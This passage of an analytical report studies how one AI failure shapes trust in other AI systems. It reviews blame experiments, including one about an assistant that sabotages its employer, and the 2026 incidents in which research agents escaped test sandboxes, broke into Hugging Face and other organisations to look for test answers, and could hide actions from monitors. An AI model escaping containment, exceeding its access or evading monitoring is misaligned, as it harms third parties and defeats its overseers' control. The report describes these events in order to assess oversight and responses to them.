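Longoni and colleagues explain the effect with a familiar finding from social psychology, that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, participants rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Humans averaged 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. If people see all algorithms as alike, they would treat one algorithm's failure as a warning about the rest, but they would infer little about other officials from one official's carelessness.

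Their second study tested this explanation with 502 people. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same job (4.46). They again thought another algorithm was more likely to fail than another person (5.44 against 4.77). In a statistical analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of this 0.67-point difference. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms similar to justify their prediction.

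Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spillover in four newer experiments. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, they attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, rather than to perceived similarity between systems. Their explanation suggests that suppliers need to show they have corrected the fault to limit the damage after a failure, whereas the similarity explanation suggests that competitors need to explain how their systems differ.

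People may also be right to see some AI systems as alike. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies either hire various contractors or build their own algorithms, so their systems are unlikely to be similar. But many companies with AI agents rent the same few models, so a shopper who assumes that two retailers' refund agents share a flaw will often be right. Separately built systems can also share weaknesses. A 2023 analysis of deployed machine-learning systems, led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, found "homogeneous outcomes" across models. Some spillover is therefore reasonable, and these experiments can't distinguish it from prejudice.

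### Convincing people that the systems differ

The third study by Longoni and colleagues varied how similar the algorithms seemed. All 403 participants read that most of Michigan's unemployment benefit calculations had been wrong, then judged how likely a mistake was in Arkansas. Those given no further information rated a mistake by the Arkansas algorithm as more likely (5.28) than a mistake by an Arkansas official (4.39). Other participants also read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Their average ratings were 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the official, a difference that could be due to chance.

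Blaming one firm for a failure is more likely to prevent a wider retreat from AI if customers believe that suppliers' products really differ, as Waymo claimed of its cars after the Tempe crash.

A real competitor would find it harder to persuade people than the experimenters did. Participants received the information from a neutral source, nobody disputed it, and the wording was about as strong as it could be. A company that says its own AI is different has an interest in saying so, and if it rents the same model as the company that failed, the claim may be false. The message also removed only the extra suspicion of algorithms. Participants still leaned towards expecting the second algorithm to make mistakes (4.64), about as much as they did for a person.

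In a further study with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same benefits scandal to an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. People therefore generalize less from a scandal when they think of it as a company's failure than when they think of it as an algorithm's.

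But participants assumed that people had made the brand's mistakes, so the study compares an AI failure with an ordinary corporate one. News reports about AI usually mention both the company and the technology, as in "OpenAI's agents" or "a Cruise taxi". Whether people also blame other suppliers for a failure may depend on whether they remember the company or the technology.

### Letting a person make the final decision

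The fifth study tested human oversight. Its 304 participants read that most of Michigan's disability benefit calculations had been wrong, then judged a system that Ohio might introduce. Participants who read that an algorithm had failed in Michigan gave an average rating of 5.39 to an Ohio algorithm that decided alone. The average was 4.30 when the Ohio algorithm made only an initial calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants who read about a human failure and then judged a human official gave an average of 4.60, not significantly different from 4.30.

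The failure in Michigan evidently didn't make people think that every use of the software was dangerous. This gives some support to the view that, after a disaster, the public would accept AI under tighter conditions rather than insist on getting rid of it. However, participants were reassured when a person decided every case, which amounts to a retreat from autonomous AI. Longoni and colleagues did not test safeguards that would let an agent keep acting alone, such as a cap on unsupervised refunds or a clerk who reviews only the large ones. They also asked how likely an error was, not which arrangement people would prefer.

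Participants did not know how carefully the Ohio official would check the algorithm's work. If a person's mere presence reassures the public, companies could restore confidence with a clerk who approves everything without checking it.

Human supervision doesn't always help a company's reputation, either. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 368 people about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with faulty cruise control. Some read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others read that employees had. The company then promised more supervision of its manufacturing, either by managers or by technology. The table gives participants' average opinion of the company on a scale from 1 to 7.

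| Source of the mistake | More supervision by managers | More supervision by technology |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees | 4.63 | 4.15 |

Srinivasan and Abi conclude that companies should not publicise human supervision after an algorithm fails. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that people like a remedy aimed at whatever went wrong. It isn't obvious that more managers would repair a faulty algorithm or that more technology would make employees careful.

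This result doesn't directly contradict the fifth study. Extra managers in a car company are different from an official who decides each claim, and people can expect fewer errors from a company without liking it more. But a retailer that puts clerks back in charge of refunds should not assume customers will be grateful, especially if refunds become slower.

### An assistant that sabotages its employer

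*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied spillover from deliberate misconduct rather than from an honest mistake such as a miscalculated benefit. Participants read about an office assistant that intentionally downloaded malicious software onto company equipment so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them got into trouble. A comparison group read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and did its job. The comparison group is an advantage over the benefits studies because it shows what people thought of AI when nothing had gone wrong.

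Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. After the sabotage, the average rating for chatbot assistants in general was 3.93 out of 7, compared with 2.74 in the comparison group. For human assistants in general, it was 3.49, compared with 2.67. One assistant's misconduct therefore raised the ratings for assistants of its kind in both cases, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

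In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's misconduct raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while the human's misconduct barely changed the rating of all humans (4.15 compared with 4.05). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

The double standard is in how much people changed their minds, not in their final views. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally. People also know much less about AI than about humans, so one example should affect their view of AI more. Manoli and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they did not test why the spillover happened. They also changed several things between the two experiments, so it isn't clear which change removed the spillover to humans.

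The first experiment may be the better guide for companies that use AI agents, because a retailer choosing between an AI refund agent and clerks is comparing two ways of doing one job, rather than all AI with all of humanity. The experiment suggests that a scandal would damage either group, but it gives no firm evidence that it would damage AI agents more.

Both experiments probably had unusually attentive readers. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of their recruits for failing to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human. Someone who skims a headline could generalise more, or fail to notice that AI was involved.

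### Forgiving the company and distrusting the technology

In eight experiments, Srinivasan and Abi examined how consumers respond to a company after a harmful mistake. In most of their comparisons, people judged the company less harshly when an algorithm was responsible, which seems at first to be the opposite of spillover. In a preliminary study, participants read about an investment company that had lost its customers' money. Their average opinion of the company was 4.55 out of 7 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager had. When there was no mistake, the company scored 5.55 with algorithms and 5.31 with employees, so the algorithm's error still lowered opinion of the company by a full point.

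Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm than in a person. In their car recall study, participants rated the algorithm as less able than the employees to plan, think and tell right from wrong (3.65 against 4.87), and as less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11). These judgments partly explained why participants thought better of the company when the algorithm was at fault.

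The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different judgements. Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly refuses hundreds of refunds. A customer may forgive the shop, thinking that the AI made the mistake and the managers meant no harm, but still expect the AI at the next shop to do the same thing. If a rude clerk had refused the refunds, the customer might be angrier with the first shop but have no particular worry about the second. An algorithm's failure can therefore harm the company responsible less, and its competitors more, than a human's failure would.

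If so, companies have conflicting interests after a failure. The company responsible has a reason to describe it as a problem with AI in general, since people will then blame the company less, while its competitors have a reason to describe it as one company's carelessness. The idea that AI can keep spreading if one firm takes the blame depends on people accepting the competitors' account, and the company at fault may be promoting the opposite one.

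The leniency may not extend to today's AI agents. In four of the experiments, Srinivasan and Abi made the algorithm seem more human by changing either the algorithm or its task. The figures are again average opinions of the organisation after a mistake.

| What changed | Plain algorithm or task | More humanlike version | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investment algorithm had a name, Charles | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
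| Twitter's algorithm used machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| The algorithm, a fashion stylist, interacted with customers | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with it |
| The university's algorithm judged personality, not test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 for test scores, 4.28 for personality |

In the first three cases the advantage over employees disappeared, and in the fourth it reversed. Many AI agents have names, rely on machine learning, talk to customers and make subjective decisions, so a company that uses one will probably be blamed as much for its mistakes as for a human's. *When Influencers Are Wrong* (Au, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, also found that people often blamed a brand more for a failed product if an AI influencer had promoted it than if a human had. A thesis is weak evidence, but AI influencers are among the most humanlike kinds of software.

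The table also complicates Dai and colleagues' explanation that people distrust all AI because they think it can't learn. If that is right, a supplier might limit the spillover to other suppliers by advertising that its system does learn, but the Twitter experiment suggests that people would then blame the company more for the system's mistakes.

### AI that chooses its own methods

Most of the older experiments involve software that calculates or sorts things. An AI agent can also decide how to reach a goal, which gives people another reason to hold it responsible. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI hacks bank accounts to do it. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4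 against 42.2).

That experiment offers no direct evidence on whether blame stays with one firm, because participants rated only the AI and its user. Participants who held the developer responsible could express that only by blaming the AI. Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues named an AI supplier in their stories, so their participants had no particular firm to blame and no competitor to compare it with.

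Software can't pay damages, so someone else has to bear any share of the fault that jurors assign to an AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines where that share goes by having mock jurors divide the blame twice, first with the AI system as one of the parties and then without it. Under strict product liability, the AI's whole share could go to the company that deployed it, even without proof of negligence. If jurors instead spread it among the other parties, including the victim, that company would have less reason to restrict or abandon its agent. The cost of a failure to the retailer, L in the earlier model, depends heavily on how the AI's share is reassigned.

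A marketing professor at Harvard writes in Harvard Business Review (2025) that people are likely to react to an AI failure by losing trust in other AI systems, and by placing more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do. The article's examples include Cruise and Tesla. If the article is right, competitors could more easily contain the damage from a failure by a firm known for exaggeration, because they could use its advertising to single it out.

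Spillover can also spread between companies that use AI, whoever supplies it. In *Managing Spillover Crises in the Age of Generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) argue that a crisis at one organisation can damage the reputations of others in its sector. In 2023, Sports Illustrated was found to have published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and other media outlets came under scrutiny too. In such a case, a publisher can't protect itself by changing its AI supplier, because readers object to the practice and not to a particular product. It would have to show that it doesn't use AI in that way, so one industry could cut back on AI while others keep using it.

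### From a rating to a cancelled contract

Most participants in the benefits studies received 35 cents for reading a short story and moving a few sliders. A half-point increase on a seven-point scale doesn't show that a manager would accept the cost of cancelling a refund agent.

Longoni and colleagues came closer to testing a real decision. Participants read about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then rated whether they would apply for a public service that used the same kind of decision-maker, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For the consumer protection service, the scale ran from 1 (definitely submit a complaint) to 7 (definitely not).

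| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In every case, people were more reluctant when an algorithm was involved. They still leaned towards applying for disability benefits, which are valuable and hard to replace, but slightly against using the consumer protection service, which most people can do without. The studies used different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people put up with a system they distrust when they have few alternatives.

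Expecting another error explained only about a quarter to a third of the extra reluctance in these three studies. The rest may have come from a dislike of having an algorithm decide such things at all. People could have had that dislike before the failure, in which case we could learn little from it about what an accident changes.

Srinivasan and Abi measured behaviour with real money, but indirectly. In one experiment, participants could donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through an electronics company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. With only 157 participants and widely varying donations, a few generous people could account for much of the gap. In a larger experiment, 372 participants could donate from a possible $5 bonus, and they gave an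 average of $2.05 after an algorithm's mistake and $1.57 after a manager's. However, refusing to donate through a company is much easier than giving up a product you depend on.

There is better evidence that people use an AI less when its errors cost them money. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people had a financial incentive to judge well when to use generative AI to make diagrams. The researchers made the AI fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Participants who saw more errors used it less, and errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. But the participants were using the tool that made the errors, whereas after a public disaster most companies would be learning about somebody else's system, and their own might have worked well for months.

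In the retailer's example, one failure elsewhere raised the estimated yearly risk from 2% to 3.9%. If its managers saw all agents as so alike that they counted the failure twice, the estimate would be 5.8%, and they would still add the guardrail and keep the agent. If they had started with only a tenth of the evidence, counting the failure twice would raise the estimate to 30%, not far below the 34% at which even a guarded agent stops being worthwhile.

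Longoni and colleagues mention a case similar to the retailer's. Best Buy hired a firm called The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored customers' behaviour and limited what they could return. It wrongly banned many of them, and the resulting class action also targeted other companies that had automated their refund policies. This could be an example of spillover, but if those companies used the same scoring service, their customers were complaining about the same system.

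The experiments may be a better guide to politics than to business. A voter who reads about a disaster and decides that all AI is dangerous can support a ban without giving up anything valuable, just as participants could state an opinion without giving anything up. But the voter's reaction would have to last until a government could act on it, and these studies mostly recorded opinions within minutes of participants reading the story.

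## What developers and users did after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The companies that had to respond had much more at stake than participants in the blame experiments, who could lose at most a few dollars. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic paused some of their work and added new controls. Their customers seem to have kept using agents, though several American banks put tighter limits on theirs. The evidence about the developers is much better than the evidence about the customers.

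### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident happened while the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents responsible ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the tests lacked many of the safeguards that apply to customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, leaving one another messages and searching outside systems for answers to the test questions. Starting on July 11, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

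The attack did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it. Some noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was unrelated to their task, and a few refused to take part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI reported no effect on its own products or customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could change people's beliefs about larger dangers.

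Other incidents happened or came to light over the next four months:

- July 30: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests.
- July and August: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between them disclosed five cases of agents escaping from test environments and reaching other organisations' systems, by the count of Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. In a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.
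- September 20: An OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.
- September 26: Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most with no known real-world harm, according to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*.
- October 20: About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI for confidential data, as andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) recounts. The research company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. It said they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.
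- October 23: OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.
- Late November: A security specialist said on CNN that AI agents had stolen an unnamed company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified his account, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026).

Most of the incidents whose details are public happened during tests or experiments. They did not involve agents like the retailer's, which do routine work for a business and deal with its customers.

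Companies have also been slow to report incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures included a full account of the cause, and only 12% included the exact model and version, so a customer who wanted to avoid the faulty model often could not have identified it.

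### How long the developers stopped

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It quarantined the research model behind the attack and moved staff to security and safety work.

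Before restarting, OpenAI imposed new rules. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main public model that July, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, automated monitors must now read its written reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A more powerful model still reached the market soon after these precautions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, says that the company's new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, "Critical", and released it that month with stronger safeguards.

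OpenAI paused again after the incident of September 20. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. OpenAI therefore went without some of its most capable agents, which is the clearest case in 2026 of an organisation halting autonomous AI because of a failure. It restarted on October 1 after barring internet access during training.

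OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was not good enough at staying within what a user had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

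Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In October it told prospective investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| Decision | Length | Type of response |
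|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Temporary pause |
| OpenAI requires monitoring of stronger models in training and tests | Continuing | Guardrail |
| OpenAI stops training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Temporary pause |
| OpenAI restarts training without internet access | From October 1 | Guardrail |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months until GPT-6.2 | Guardrail on releases |
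| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Temporary pause |

None of these decisions was a retreat, and none took away a model that customers were already using.

Competition probably helped keep the pauses short. OpenAI said its security work came at significant cost and delayed its research. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down but would slow down itself only if its rivals did too. The retailers in the earlier model faced the same problem.

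It is unclear how well the new guardrails work. OpenAI's September incident came less than four weeks after it described its improvements. During the second pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses on October 22. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

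### Banks kept their agents and limited them

The most detailed evidence about users comes from Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (November 2026). All major American banks use AI agents, for instance in payments and wealth management. No bank had suffered an incident like Hugging Face's, but several set up teams to study the attack and look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

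Unnamed sources told Reuters that banks had restricted which systems their agents could reach and which passwords they could use. Some had also limited how long an agent could keep working or how much it could do. Banks were reviewing kill switches and moving records of the agents' activity to places where the agents could not alter them.

The banks therefore applied the lesson of a failure in OpenAI's research tests to agents they had developed themselves. This is a kind of spillover, but it led to guardrails rather than a retreat from using agents. In the retailer's example, a failure elsewhere had the same effect.

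One source said the attack had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. If so, the incident discouraged some new uses of AI, which the diffusion equation suggests is the greater danger to a young technology. But this is only one person's impression, and a bank that delays buying the newest model can keep running its existing agents on an older one.

Some banks were also testing how they would process loans or detect fraud if they had to shut an agent down. They wanted to be able to keep operating in an emergency, but the tests also preserve an alternative to the agents. After a worse accident, a bank that regularly practises working without its agents could give them up more easily than a retailer that has dismissed its clerks.

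Banks were already blocking outside companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts before the July attack, so the attack does not explain that ban. Banks are also unusual users because they have large security departments, long experience of controlling what employees can access, and regulators to answer to. A small business that read about Hugging Face may have changed nothing.

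ITWeb asked security professionals, mostly from companies with business in South Africa, about the incident in October. Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 said nobody she spoke to was cancelling an agent programme. Boards were instead asking what an agent could access, whether anyone watched it in real time, and whether the supplier could prove that it kept its own models contained. The incident also gave some companies a reason to buy AI agents. Richard Ford of Integrity360 said customers had begun asking for agents to attack their systems and find weaknesses before attackers did.

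Most of these people work for companies that sell security or AI products, and those companies profit when customers worry about their agents but keep using them. A manager who has cancelled an agent programme also has less reason to talk to a security supplier about it. Their accounts are good evidence that many customers asked for more controls, but weak evidence of how many stopped using agents.

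### What the revenue figures leave out

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $40 billion by August. It had risen 35% in the quarter to date, which the article credits to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. Neither figure is audited, and the two reports may not have measured quite the same thing, since an increase of up to 75% in about six weeks would be extraordinary.

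Anthropic also kept growing. It made $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to thezvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

These totals rule out a mass departure of customers from AI, but they are weak evidence about autonomy. OpenAI's reported 1.2 billion weekly users include people who only ask a chatbot questions. Revenue is a somewhat better guide because, as Marcus points out, agents use far more computing than chatbots. But a retailer that went back to having a clerk approve its agent's actions would still pay for the agent's work, so its supplier's revenue might not change.

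Growth can also hide the loss of customers. Anthropic's prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who cut back or left. If the rate would have been 1,000% but customers responsible for a tenth of the spending had quit in August, the prospectus would still show 900%, and an investor could not tell from that figure alone that they had left.

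The attack's effect is hard to measure, mainly because news of it reached American companies at about the same time, so nobody can compare those that heard about it with similar ones that did not. Several new models released between July and September, including GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Astra, may also have affected demand. OpenAI's revenue might have grown even faster without the attack, or the publicity about what its agents could do might have attracted customers.

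About two months after the attack, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. A manager at the software company Cloudera told ITWeb that this showed nobody was abandoning open AI infrastructure. The deal suggests that the breach had not ruined Hugging Face's business. However, Hugging Face was the victim, so the price is weak evidence of whether other companies still trusted agents to act alone.

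### Few signs that customers left OpenAI

If customers had blamed OpenAI in particular, they could have moved to Anthropic. Monthly figures from Ramp, a corporate card provider, give some idea of whether they did. Ramp's index uses billing data from about 70,000 companies, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of the businesses in the index paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The share paying Elon Musk's xAI rose by 0.94 points to 4%, while OpenAI "underperformed". The shift may not be a reaction to OpenAI being at fault, because the company did not announce its responsibility until July 21 and had been losing ground for much of the year.

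In August, the first full month in which customers could react, Anthropic's share rose by only 0.34 points, to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. If customers had rushed from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's gain should have been larger than July's. By then Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own, so it may not have looked like a safer choice.

Ramp also found that overall business adoption of AI slowed in August. The attack may have put newcomers off, but Ramp had also called adoption slower than expected in the previous month's letter. It attributed the threat to developers' revenue to cheaper models and weak demand for Anthropic's expensive Fable 5. Ramp's index also counts any paid subscription or use, so it can't separate agents from chatbots.

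Over the whole quarter, revenue moved in OpenAI's favour. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. Together with the first-half total, this implies growth of almost 150% in the second quarter. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, rules on data retention, and the quality of Astra. OpenAI, which was responsible for the best-known failure of the year, was apparently winning business from Anthropic, its closest competitor, because it had a better or cheaper product.

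### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A clearer example of supplier switching came before the attack and did not involve an accident. In mid-June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, but its other models stayed available. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons and argued that other public models could find the same fairly simple software flaws. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after roughly 18 days, according to Anuma's *Fable 5 Is Back. The Gate Stayed* (2026).

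The suspension illustrates a chokepoint well, because one government decision cut off every user of a leading model at once. But many users could switch to another model. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use models from many suppliers, kept growing in June. Anthropic's share of that traffic shrank, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models, grew.

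Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* adds that MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the suspension. Kilo sells coding tools that work with many models, so it had an interest in telling customers they could manage without Fable.

Some of the damage to Anthropic outlasted the suspension. On July 12, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. By then, part of that uncertainty came from Anthropic's own plan to remove the model from its subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) credits competition from GPT-5.6 with forcing Anthropic to keep Fable in its more expensive plans. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mostly because of the government's order, but later recovered.

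The suspension supports the earlier calculation, in which a retailer that loses its model finds another supplier instead of going back to clerks. But this was an easy case, because few companies can have depended on a model as new as Fable for long, and customers had no reason to think that other models were dangerous. Changing suppliers would protect them much less after an accident caused by a flaw common to many models.

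### A warning about AI or about OpenAI

How customers should have reacted depends partly on what caused the attack. If OpenAI's agents escaped because OpenAI was careless, a bank with better controls has little to fear, but if any sufficiently capable agent might do the same, the bank has reason to restrict its own agents, whoever built them.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames OpenAI for not restricting its agents properly. He argues that journalists and researchers then repeated an exaggerated story about powerful machines, which suits the companies that sell them. He objects in particular to claims that the agents had formed a society or civilisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more alarmed. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

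OpenAI's admissions give Higgins considerable support. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also criticises the company's monitoring and governance.

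OpenAI had tools that could have prevented the attack. If its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around them.

Outside evidence about OpenAI's controls is scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Higgins points out that METR did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how thoroughly OpenAI had investigated itself. OpenAI is fairly credible when it admits mistakes, but less credible when it says it has corrected them.

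Higgins goes too far when he says the agents were coordinating as instructed and not really hacking. OpenAI says it had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments where the behaviour developed, and that the agents used previously unknown security flaws to get out. Some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the model did not behave as its developer intended) as of security.

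Anthropic and Meta reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, and the agents that probed Epoch AI's website apparently ran on a Google model. However, Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and Trajectory Labs had deliberately pushed its agents to keep trying. These cases suggest that several developers' models will break rules when a task is hard and the controls are weak, but they do not show how often agents would do so in ordinary work with the usual safeguards.

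Even a hundredfold reduction in misbehavior might not be enough for a widely used agent. If an agent misbehaved in one of every 10 runs without safeguards, that reduction would lower the rate to one in 1,000, and a million runs would still produce about 1,000 incidents. The initial rate and the number of runs are invented, but OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction on very difficult hacking tasks, which have little in common with paying refunds.

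The experiments on blame suggested that a company at fault gains by describing its failure as a problem with AI in general. OpenAI partly did this, saying that other companies' models would soon have comparable abilities and that the whole industry needed to respond, but it also accepted that its own safeguards had fallen short. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher called the attack a "watershed moment for computer security" at the Black Hat security conference in August. That description could frighten customers, but it also makes OpenAI's product sound impressively capable.

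Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, made the strongest recommendation, a temporary recall of general-purpose agents until their developers could control them. This would have stopped customers' agents as well as the developers' experiments, which is much more than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

### Whether enough went wrong to test the question

The agents could have done far more damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). The attack did not cause a power cut or bring down a major company, the kinds of failure Hinton and Wooldridge had in mind.

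The attack should also have only slightly changed the retailer's estimate of its own risk. A research model without its usual safeguards is not much like a refund agent. If the retailer therefore counts the attack as a tenth of a failure, its estimate of the yearly risk rises from 2% to 1.1/50.1, or about 2.2%. That is enough to justify the guardrail in the example, which is worth buying when the risk is above 2%. Twenty such incidents would raise the estimate to 5.8%, still too low to justify giving up even an unguarded agent.

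The banks' response is about what this model predicts after a small shock, so it doesn't show whether they would also keep their agents after a large one.

Who was harmed mattered, as well as how much. OpenAI's agents damaged another company's systems, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Trout's distinction between customers and third parties suggests that those customers, who could have punished OpenAI by taking their business elsewhere, had little reason to do so. A flaw that made thousands of AI agents send refunds to the wrong people would test customers' loyalty much better, even if the total loss were modest.

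Three Mile Island provoked a strong reaction without killing anyone, but a reactor accident frightens the people who live nearby, and the American nuclear industry was already in trouble. The attack on Hugging Face mostly worried specialists, and it came while demand for AI was growing very fast.

Investors seemed willing to accept the risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could gain access to other companies' systems, and that the consequences could become more severe as the models become more autonomous, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had postponed its own stock market listing until 2027.

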